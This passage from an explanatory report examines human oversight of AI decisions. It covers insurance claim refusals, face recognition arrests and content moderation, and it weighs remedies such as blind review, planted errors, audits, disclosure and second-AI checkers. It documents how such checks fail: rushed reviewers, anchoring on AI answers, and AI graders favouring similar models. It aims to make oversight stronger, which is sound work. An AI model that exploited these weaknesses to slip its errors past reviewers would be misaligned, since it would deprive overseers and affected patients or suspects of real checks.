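Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it is hard to document a deficiency without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The first doctor had apparently not seen the evidence, but the second cited van Terheyden's records, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the second refusal.

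Cigna's system saved money partly because nobody read the files. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary refusal, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review of each claim would have cost more than the refusal saved.

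Patients seldom appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal. At that rate, 95 of every 100 wrong refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. The national rate may be even lower. According to a report carried by OPB, American insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. An insurer that judged its reviewers by the number of successful appeals would miss almost all of their mistakes.

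Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a California federal court in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify billing codes. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the lawsuit but let the rest proceed. Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge did not accept that this wording allowed an algorithm to decide.

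Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

The wording of Arizona's law seems to rule out signing refusals in batches. California's law clearly bars an insurer from leaving the decision to software, but a doctor who spends ten seconds on a file has still made a decision of some kind. Neither law sets a minimum review time. To find out whether the doctor had read the file, a regulator would need a record of what she opened and for how long.

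### What a faster review misses

Faster review can look like an improvement if nobody counts the errors it misses. In a hypothetical example, an AI flags 1,000 items and is wrong about 50 of them. Reviewers who spend 60 seconds on each item catch 40 of the errors, and reviewers who spend 8 seconds catch 15. For simplicity, the example assumes that neither group rejects a correct output.

| | No review | 8 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
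|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 0 hours | 2.2 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Errors caught | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Final decisions that are right | 95% | 96.5% | 99% |

A manager who counts items per hour would find the fast reviewers 7.5 times as productive. Each additional error that the slower reviewers catch takes about 35 minutes of work. That may be too long to spend on a deleted holiday photo, but it is worthwhile if the error would leave a patient with a bill for several hundred dollars.

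The two groups have nearly the same overall accuracy because most of the outputs were right to begin with. In this example, someone who approved everything without looking would meet the 95% accuracy target set for the Indian moderators.

Apart from workload, rarity itself makes errors harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

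People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner. Later experiments found that they also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Both habits suit someone who wants to be right most of the time, since "nothing there" is nearly always correct, but they don't suit an airport baggage screener, whose job is to find the exception. When Karla Evans and colleagues added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% in a session where half the cases had cancer.

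A reviewer who checks an AI's decisions is also looking for something unusual. Finding a wrongly removed post is a different task from spotting a hammer, but the effect probably carries over to some degree. As the AI improves, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. At Wolfe's miss rates, reviewers checking 10,000 outputs would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors made by an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and 30 of the 100 errors made by an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. The better AI is still much safer, but its reviewers would catch only 70% of its errors, so an organization that assumed they would keep catching 84% would be too optimistic.

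### Effort and blame

Disagreeing with an AI often takes more work than agreeing. A moderator may have to name the rule that applies, and an insurance doctor may have to write a justification. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a randomized experiment with 2,784 online participants to test how this extra work affects reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites their study.

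Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. All participants had to say whether each figure was right, and half also had to enter the correct value for any figure they said was wrong.

The participants who had to supply a value made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort apparently made people less willing to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was right. This is a problem if a reviewer's main job is to catch errors, but it might help a reviewer who rejects too much.

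The researchers also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the bonus was too small or too unlikely to matter, or because participants were already trying hard. People with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors, so a company that recruits reviewers from among the software's enthusiasts may catch fewer of its mistakes.

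The task was short and done by online workers, and more than half of the figures that counted toward the results were wrong. A moderator who has to justify a disagreement for the 600th time in a shift may react more strongly than they did, but a professional who could lose a license may be more willing to make the effort.

Reviewers also have to think about blame. A doctor who follows a mistaken AI can point out that the software made the same mistake, but if she overrides a correct one, the record shows that she ignored a warning. Suppose she expects twice as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong, her expected blame is p for following it and 2(1 − p) for overriding it, so overriding is safer for her only if p is more than two thirds. Even if she thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong, agreeing with it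 protects her better.

Research with mock jurors suggests that this fear is reasonable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the role of the AI varied.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
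|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality that the radiologist missed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist's case with jurors much more than agreeing with a mistaken one helped it. A radiologist who knew this would be inclined to accept whatever the AI flags, including its false alarms. The experiment did not cover lawsuits over unnecessary biopsies after false alarms, so it shows only part of the radiologist's legal risk. Telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms made them more forgiving of the radiologist in the brain bleed case.

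In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked mock jurors to judge doctors who had received treatment advice from an AI. Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care, but they got no similar protection from rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead.

Lawsuits may be a weaker incentive for the insurance doctors and moderators described above. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, and a wrong refusal would be reconsidered only if the patient appealed. A doctor who opened every file would have fallen behind her colleagues on the scorecard and gained little from the extra work.

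### The case for quick review

Many AI outputs are easy to check and don't need a full minute. A moderator can often recognize pornography or an obvious scam in a second or two, and spending a minute to confirm it takes time away from difficult cases. Extra time also doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Their right and wrong answers both took 55 seconds on average.

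The best argument for quick review is that it frees up time for the items most likely to matter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Only about 0.29% were hateful. No software they tested could classify hate speech reliably, but the better models were good at ranking tweets, and about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.

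Based on averages across languages, reviewers who read the top-ranked 32,000 of a million tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in nearly 670 among the rest. Ranking therefore saves time, and it should also help reviewers notice hateful tweets by making them less rare. In a simulation using the platform's reported staffing, this approach prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, so the number of reviewers was the main obstacle.

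The same approach can be used to look for an AI's mistakes. In the earlier example, if software could pick out 200 difficult items containing 40 of the 50 errors, reviewers could spend 60 seconds on each of those and 8 seconds on each of the other 800. At the same catch rates as before, they would find 35 errors in 5.1 hours, compared with 40 in 16.7 hours if they spent 60 seconds on every item.

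Giving difficult items more review time depends on knowing which items are difficult. If the 200 items contained only 10 of the errors, as a random selection would, the reviewers would catch 20 errors in the same 5.1 hours. An AI's confidence is an imperfect guide because it rates some of its worst mistakes as near certain. The people who sort the items would have to check some of the supposedly easy ones in full to find out how many errors they contain.

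The consequences of a mistake matter as much as the difficulty of the decision. Before Cigna put the nerve test on its list, it paid every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. Some of those payments were probably unnecessary, but the insurer could absorb a few hundred dollars more easily than a patient could. An algorithm needs little review when it instantly approves routine claims but much more when it refuses them, because a patient who is wrongly refused has to pay and will probably never appeal.

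## Changes that make a check more independent

With five minutes for each claim, Cigna's doctors could at least read the patient's file, but extra time doesn't remove the influence of an answer already on the screen. It also does little to help a detective whose only witness saw the suspect's photo because of a face match. These weaknesses need different remedies, some of which researchers have tested directly. The evidence for others comes from related fields such as fingerprint analysis.

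### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In a blind review, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI's. This addresses anchoring, because the AI can't shift a judgment already recorded. It also shows what the reviewer thought without help. Nobody knew this in the hospital system where radiologists rejected fewer and fewer of the blood clots an AI flagged.

In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI. Some recorded a provisional reading of each X-ray before seeing the AI's findings, and others saw the findings immediately. Those who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer. However, they were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

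Blind review can therefore make reviewers stubborn, which is a problem if the AI is more accurate than they are. One solution is to have a third person settle the disagreements. Suppose that an AI and a reviewer are each wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 180 times, and a third person who looked at those cases would see 90 of the AI's 100 errors. The other 10 would get through because the reviewer made the same mistake. This approach requires 180 extra reviews, and the first reviewer has to judge every case from scratch.

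If reviewers can revise their answers after seeing the AI's, they may anchor on it again. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved an average of 54% of the way from their initial estimates toward an AI's. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. An organization that allows revisions should keep both answers so an auditor can see how far each reviewer moved and whether the revised answer was better.

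### Sequential unmasking in a face search

Forensic scientists have a more detailed version of blind review called sequential unmasking. Examiners study the evidence from the crime scene first and receive other information in a planned order. They never see information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's confession. If relevant information could bias them, they receive it as late as possible and document its effect.

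*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* applies this approach to the candidate list. In the strictest version, the system hides the similarity scores, shuffles the candidates and leaves out their criminal records. A milder version reveals the scores after the examiner has recorded a decision, which she may then change if she documents the change. This lets a supervisor see when she changed a rejection to a match after seeing the scores, but it doesn't prevent bias.

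Stewart and Kukucka also borrow from research on eyewitness lineups. They suggest reminding examiners that the culprit may not be on the list, and showing candidates one at a time so that examiners don't simply pick the most similar face.

Nobody has yet shown that the full package reduces wrong leads in real face searches. In Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment, random scores did not change whom participants picked, so hiding the scores might accomplish less than hiding criminal records. Hiding scores also discards information, since the top candidate is often the right one when the image is good. The milder version keeps this information. When a search returns 243 candidates, shuffling also prevents an examiner from starting with the most promising ones, so an agency would have to shorten the list before shuffling it.

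There is only weak evidence that training examiners to resist bias works. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students. Many users of face recognition have also had no training. According to a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which Stewart and Kukucka also cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training.

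### Faces that cannot be the culprit

Stewart and Kukucka propose adding known-innocent faces to candidate lists, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. Every face on an ordinary candidate list belongs to a possible suspect, so a wrong choice doesn't look wrong. Choosing a known-innocent face would clearly be a mistake, as it is when a witness picks a filler in a police lineup.

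Police could use these faces to estimate an examiner's error rate, which they usually don't know. Suppose half the faces on each list are known innocents who look as much like the culprit as the other candidates do. If an examiner picks a known innocent in 20 of 200 searches, she has probably also picked an innocent person from the other half about 20 times. If she sent detectives 80 leads from that other half, about a quarter were wrong. Detectives would also never receive the 20 picks of known innocents.

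The estimate depends on finding good lookalikes. The software picks the real candidates from perhaps millions of photos, so the known innocents would have to come from a large collection too. If the innocents looked less like the culprit than the real candidates did, examiners would seldom pick them and the estimated error rate would be too low.

Finally, Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague repeat the comparison without knowing the first examiner's answer. In the Woodruff case, the analyst's colleague knew which face the analyst had chosen. Two-person verification, which the EU AI Act prescribes for some face matches, would also be a stronger check if the second person worked blind. Blind repetition roughly doubles the examiners' work, and it mainly catches careless or idiosyncratic choices. Two examiners working independently can still both mistake an innocent man for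 a culprit he closely resembles.

### The Williams settlement

Blind review can improve only the comparison of faces. Police need evidence other than a face comparison to find out whether the lookalike is the culprit. In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit brought by Robert Williams, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to rules about that evidence.

Under a settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a face match alone. Before moving from a match to a photo lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, say the settlement also led to Detroit's ban on warrants based only on a match and a lineup. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law. The settlement requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police used face recognition to obtain a warrant.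 A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

The restriction on lineups may be the most valuable part. A rule about warrants stops police from relying on a contaminated identification, but by the time it applies, the witness has already studied the lookalike's face and may remember it as the culprit's. If the police never show her the photo, she can still be a useful witness against someone else.

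The effect can be large. In the earlier example, 100 face searches produced 40 guilty and 60 innocent suspects, and a witness picked 24 of each from lineups. If police needed independent evidence before a lineup, and found it for half of the guilty suspects and a tenth of the innocent ones, only 20 guilty and six innocent suspects would appear in lineups. At the same rates as before, the witness would pick 12 of the guilty suspects and two or three of the innocent ones.

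In this example the rule prevents about nine in ten mistaken identifications, but it also halves the number of correct ones. Police would have to solve the other cases another way or leave them unsolved. That is a serious drawback in a murder investigation and the best argument against the rule. A department could reduce this loss by looking harder for independent evidence.

It is hard to tell how much has changed in Detroit. Yu and Wessler list 14 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested by American police after a face match. Three of the arrests were in Detroit, between July 2019 and February 2023, and none came after the settlement. Three arrests in three and a half years is a low rate, so about two years without a known case is encouraging but weak evidence. Cases can also take a long time to become public. The audit of past warrants is a better source because it covers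 arrests that nobody has challenged.

### Evidence the software could not have influenced

One of the 14 is Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother whom officers detained in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, where someone had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn thousands of dollars. She spent six months in jail. According to Yu and Wessler, detectives relied on a face match and their own comparison of the photos. Williams had never been to Maryland, and social media posts tagged with her location would have shown her in Oklahoma. One of the fraudulent checks was made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, but nobody investigated the name.

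The posts and the name on the check had the advantage of being unrelated to her face. The same is true of fingerprints, DNA, receipts and work schedules.

Some of the best evidence, such as phone location history, is hard to get at this stage of an investigation. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. A warrant requires probable cause, which a face match alone does not supply under most departments' policies. Detectives therefore have to begin with evidence that needs no warrant, such as public posts, the suspect's height or an employer's voluntary confirmation of a shift. Beginning with the least intrusive check also protects privacy, because searching the location records of everyone on a candidate list would intrude on many innocent people.

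### Prompts, explanations and displayed uncertainty

Doctors, loan officers and moderators often have no outside evidence to collect, so designers have tried changing how the software presents its answer. These changes require little extra effort once built, and they mainly address automation bias.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface designs meant to make people think, on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to click to request it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed many. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the designs mainly helped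 people who enjoy demanding thought. A company that chose its interface by its reviewers' preferences could therefore end up with the least effective design.

Explanations are a more popular remedy, and American law on medical software relies on them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from either a normal AI model or one deliberately biased for the study. The explanations were images highlighting the areas of the X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased model, these areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

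| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Although the clinicians had enough information to see that something was wrong, the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, and even that difference could be due to chance.

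Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 participants, using mazes of varying difficulty. In a hard maze, checking a clearly marked path takes much less effort than finding one, and such explanations reduced overreliance. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to check, because the radiologist still has to judge what the patch contains.

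Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models in a 2025 experiment with 308 participants. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A source gives the reader something outside the model to check, if she opens it and the model hasn't misread it.

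Showing people an AI's uncertainty has also had mixed results. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not improve their final decisions. They suggest that a person may also need knowledge the model lacks. A moderator who sees that a classifier is only 55% confident about a post knows to look carefully, but she may not be able to judge the post any better than the classifier can.

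More information can make a check weaker. In the used-car experiment, the most detailed display improved overall accuracy but let more of the AI's errors through. Tests of a new interface should therefore measure how many errors people catch as well as overall accuracy, and include enough wrong outputs to detect a difference in the errors caught.

### Planted errors and audits of approvals

An interface that worked in an experiment may not work for a hospital's or platform's own staff. The organization can find out by planting errors, as airports have done since the 1990s. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener then learns that the threat was a test and whether she caught it, and her supervisor can track how often she misses one.

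Planted errors may also improve vigilance by making errors less rare. Experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2007, they reported that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people afterward. But planting errors can require many extra reviews. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 outputs and reviewers miss 30% of them. Adding 1,000 planted errors would raise the error rate from 1% to 10%. At Wolfe's original miss rates, reviewers would then miss only 16% of the real mistakes and catch 14 more. That is about 70 extra reviews for each additional mistake caught, which could be worthwhile for cancer scans but probably not for holiday photos.

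Measuring reviewers' performance takes far fewer planted errors. If reviewers approve 60 of 200 planted errors, they probably miss between a quarter and a third of errors like those. The organization also has to block any planted error that reviewers approve, or it would send a false refusal to a real patient.

Good results on planted errors show only that reviewers catch the kind of error the organization plants. In 2015, news outlets reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Screeners had by then been tested for years with projected images, but these test only whether someone notices a threat on an X-ray screen, while the undercover tests also involved body scanners and pat-downs. A platform that planted only obvious mistakes, such as the removal of a sunset photo, could similarly miss its reviewers'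 trouble with sarcasm.

Another problem in forensic laboratories is that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. To avoid this, the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. These take effort to prepare, because both the evidence and the paperwork have to look real.

Audits of approved outputs are simpler and use the AI's actual mistakes. Suppose that reviewers approve 10,000 outputs and correctly override another 100. An auditor checks a random sample of 300 approvals and finds that 12, or 4%, are wrong. Reviewers therefore probably approved about 400 mistakes and caught only 100 of about 500, or 20%. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong approvals could plausibly be from 2% to 7%. Even at 2%, reviewers would have caught only a third of the mistakes.

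An auditor who sees that both the AI and a reviewer approved an output could anchor on their answer. To avoid this, the organization can mix approved and overridden cases and hide the earlier decisions. It also needs an auditor who has more time or better information than the reviewer had. For example, a second moderator who spends 15 seconds on the same video may repeat the first one's mistake, and the audit would count the mistake as a correct approval.

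### Telling judges, defendants and patients

Disclosing that AI was used gives someone outside the organization a chance to find a mistake. This helps when people can't see that a check depends on AI output, as when a judge reads that a witness identified a suspect but doesn't know that software chose the suspect first.

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court considers what prosecutors owe a defendant. Miles is charged with murder over a June 2021 shooting in Jersey City. A confidential informant who had not seen the shooting watched video from two blocks away, recognized a man the informant knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram username. Police ran the profile photo through face recognition. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten results, and in another the first five results were all photos of him. The officer's report recorded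 a "positive match".

Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial and the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. The court still ordered them to identify the software, its version, its known error rates, the database and the operator, and to hand over the probe image, any edited copies and the photos that matched. The defense can use this material to question the witnesses' identifications and the investigation, or to argue that another man on the list was the culprit. The court did not order disclosure of the source code, because Miles had not yet shown that he needed it.

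The ruling applies even when prosecutors don't plan to present face recognition evidence (Knapp, 2026). This closes a large gap, since police usually describe a match as only a lead that no jury will hear about. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) says the decision covers any use of the technology in a criminal investigation. The court was slightly more cautious, calling such basic information the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases".

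The disclosure may not help Miles much on the question of who was in the video. His sister and a former girlfriend recognized him in stills taken about 90 minutes before the shooting, and people are good at recognizing faces they know well. But nobody has identified him as the shooter, and other men were nearby. The ruling also came five years after the killing. Disclosure to a defendant can prevent a wrongful conviction, but it usually comes too late to prevent the arrest.

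A judge who considers a warrant can act earlier. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) describes two other bills in the state that would begin with research. One would have the attorney general study the accuracy of the face recognition tools available to police and recommend a statewide policy. The other calls for a policy that requires officers to check AI-written police reports for accuracy and completeness.

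A duty to inform the judge works only if the officer knows where the lead came from. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her, without saying who ran the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. This left out the software's role and made the first county's suspicion look like additional support. Anyone who passes on a match should therefore have to say where it came from.

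Patients have fewer ways to use a disclosure, but they sometimes know things that an AI does not, such as which drugs they actually take. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. California requires health facilities to label AI-written messages about a patient's condition and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption makes sense if the review is thorough. But if a nurse approves 50 messages in a minute, patients lose the warning and the review gives them almost no protection.

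### A second AI as the checker

A second AI doesn't get tired and can review every case for very little money, so it is an attractive replacement for a moderator who has 15 seconds per video. Its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first AI.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 wrong. The table shows what happens as their mistakes overlap more.

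| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 850 | 50 | 100 | 94.4% |
| 90% | 890 | 90 | 20 | 90.8% |

The models that make the most similar errors agree most often, so a manager could easily mistake the worst pair for the best. In the bottom row, the second model's agreement is almost worthless because the first model is right 90% of the time anyway.

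Different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

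*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. Models that graded other models' answers favored models similar to themselves. Both papers predate the current generation of models, so the exact figures may have changed. An organization can measure the overlap on its own cases by collecting the first model's known mistakes and counting how many the second model repeats.

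Running a second algorithm takes little effort and can still provide warnings. For example, one of Michigan's two algorithms did not return Robert Williams, which could have prompted police to slow down. But if two face recognition systems agree on an innocent man who closely resembles the culprit, they may both be measuring the resemblance correctly. An AI that reads license plates would be a better check on a face match than another AI that compares faces, even if the plate reader is less accurate.

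### A protocol for one face match

A department could combine several of these remedies in an ordinary case. Suppose a man uses a stolen card to buy a laptop at 6:40 on a Tuesday evening. The store has fairly clear video of him, and a clerk served him for five minutes.

1. Before anyone runs a search, the detective records the clerk's full description of the man, including his build, voice and any tattoos. She estimates his height from the door frame in the video at about 5 feet 8 inches.
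2. An analyst looks at 20 faces in random order, one at a time. Ten belong to known innocents. She sees no names, scores or criminal records, and her instructions warn that the culprit may not be there. She records her choice and her reasons.
3. A second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing whether the analyst chose anyone. If they disagree, or if either of them picks a known innocent, the search produces no lead.
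4. If they agree on a real candidate, the detective receives his name along with the full list, the scores and a note on the quality of the image. She does not show his photo to the clerk. She compares his height and tattoos with the description, looks for his car in license plate records and asks him where he was.
5. If the evidence supports an arrest, her warrant application describes the face search and the result of every check, including any that pointed away from him.
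6. An auditor later reviews a random sample of the department's leads, including those that never led to an arrest.

Suppose that earlier audits found 30% of such leads to be right. The suspect turns out to be 5 feet 8, and a plate reader recorded his car near the store within half an hour of the purchase. With assumed rates for each finding, his chance of guilt changes as follows:

| Evidence | How often it appears if he is guilty | How often it appears if he is innocent | Chance of guilt afterward |
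|---|---|---|---|
| The lead alone | | | 30% |
| His height fits | 90% | 25% | 61% |
| His car was near the store | 50% | 2% | 97% |

If the detective had gone straight to a lineup instead, and the clerk had picked the suspect at the rates in the earlier example, the chance of guilt would have risen only from 30% to 39%.

The plate record is strong evidence because few innocent men would have had their cars there at that time. If the suspect lives around the corner, his car might be near the store on 40% of evenings whether or not he is guilty. The record would then raise the chance of guilt only from 61% to 66%, and the detective would need to keep looking.

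If he turns out to be 6 feet 2, she can drop him as a suspect the same afternoon. The clerk has never seen his photo, so the police can still use her memory of the real buyer if they find a better suspect.

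## Whether a law can require meaningful human oversight

Laws on human oversight are rarely as detailed as the protocol for the stolen-card case, which specifies what each person should do and when. They usually require a person to be involved and assume that she can catch the AI's mistakes. Ben Green's experiments with Yiling Chen on lending and pretrial release cast doubt on that assumption, and he thinks governments should stop relying on it.

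### Forty-one oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and sorts them by their main requirement. Twenty-three are laws or bills and eight are policy guidance. The other ten concern risk scores for American criminal defendants and a tool that helps child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

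| Main requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by an algorithm | 20 | The GDPR, and laws modeled on it in Kenya and Brazil | Nominal human involvement may be enough to avoid the limits |
| People must keep their discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive that a person make the final decision in high-impact cases | People often override algorithms in the wrong cases |
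| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on government face recognition | None of the documents defines the term precisely |

The documents that call for meaningful involvement suggest that it requires a reviewer who can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the output. Green argues that these conditions either don't help much or are very hard to meet.

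American judges already have full authority to overrule pretrial risk scores. In several places, they have often used it to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. London police who were supposed to check the matches from a live face recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

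Green traces the difficulty to what the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Organizations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then have the same staff supervise the machine. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own.

This evidence is a good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that people can't oversee algorithms effectively. Much of it comes from experiments with laypeople. The findings about judges are also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have fled if released. A higher detention rate may be unjust, but it doesn't by itself show that the judges predicted less accurately than the algorithm.

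### The moral crumple zone

Green also objects that an oversight policy can make a bad tool look safe. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS risk scores and had concerns about due process, and it relied on judges' discretion to address both. Green finds this circular, because the scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and changing sentences raises the court's concerns again. He slightly overstates the problem, since a score could tip a few close decisions about supervision without determining most of them. But the court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score, which suggests that a tool meant to improve sentencing made no difference in his case.

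If officials don't trust an algorithm unless people frequently overrule it, Green thinks they should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He also warns that human oversight lets an agency take credit for a tool's successes and blame its staff for the failures. Austria's public employment service had an algorithm for assessing job seekers, which it promoted as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion".

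In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains how a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who built it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

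Detroit's response to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams was similar in some ways. James Craig, then the police chief, told *60 Minutes*, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet Craig had estimated that the software would be wrong 96% of the time if police relied on it alone. He and the vendors also had more say than any detective over whether the city used it.

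Operators can still deserve blame under the idea of a crumple zone, and Green does not want to make them completely immune. If the allegations about Robert Dillon's arrest are true, the officer withheld from the judge license plate data that pointed away from Dillon, and he deserves a good deal of blame. A moderator who wrongly approves a removal after 15 seconds deserves much less, since she did not choose how long she had or what she could see.

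### Proof before adoption

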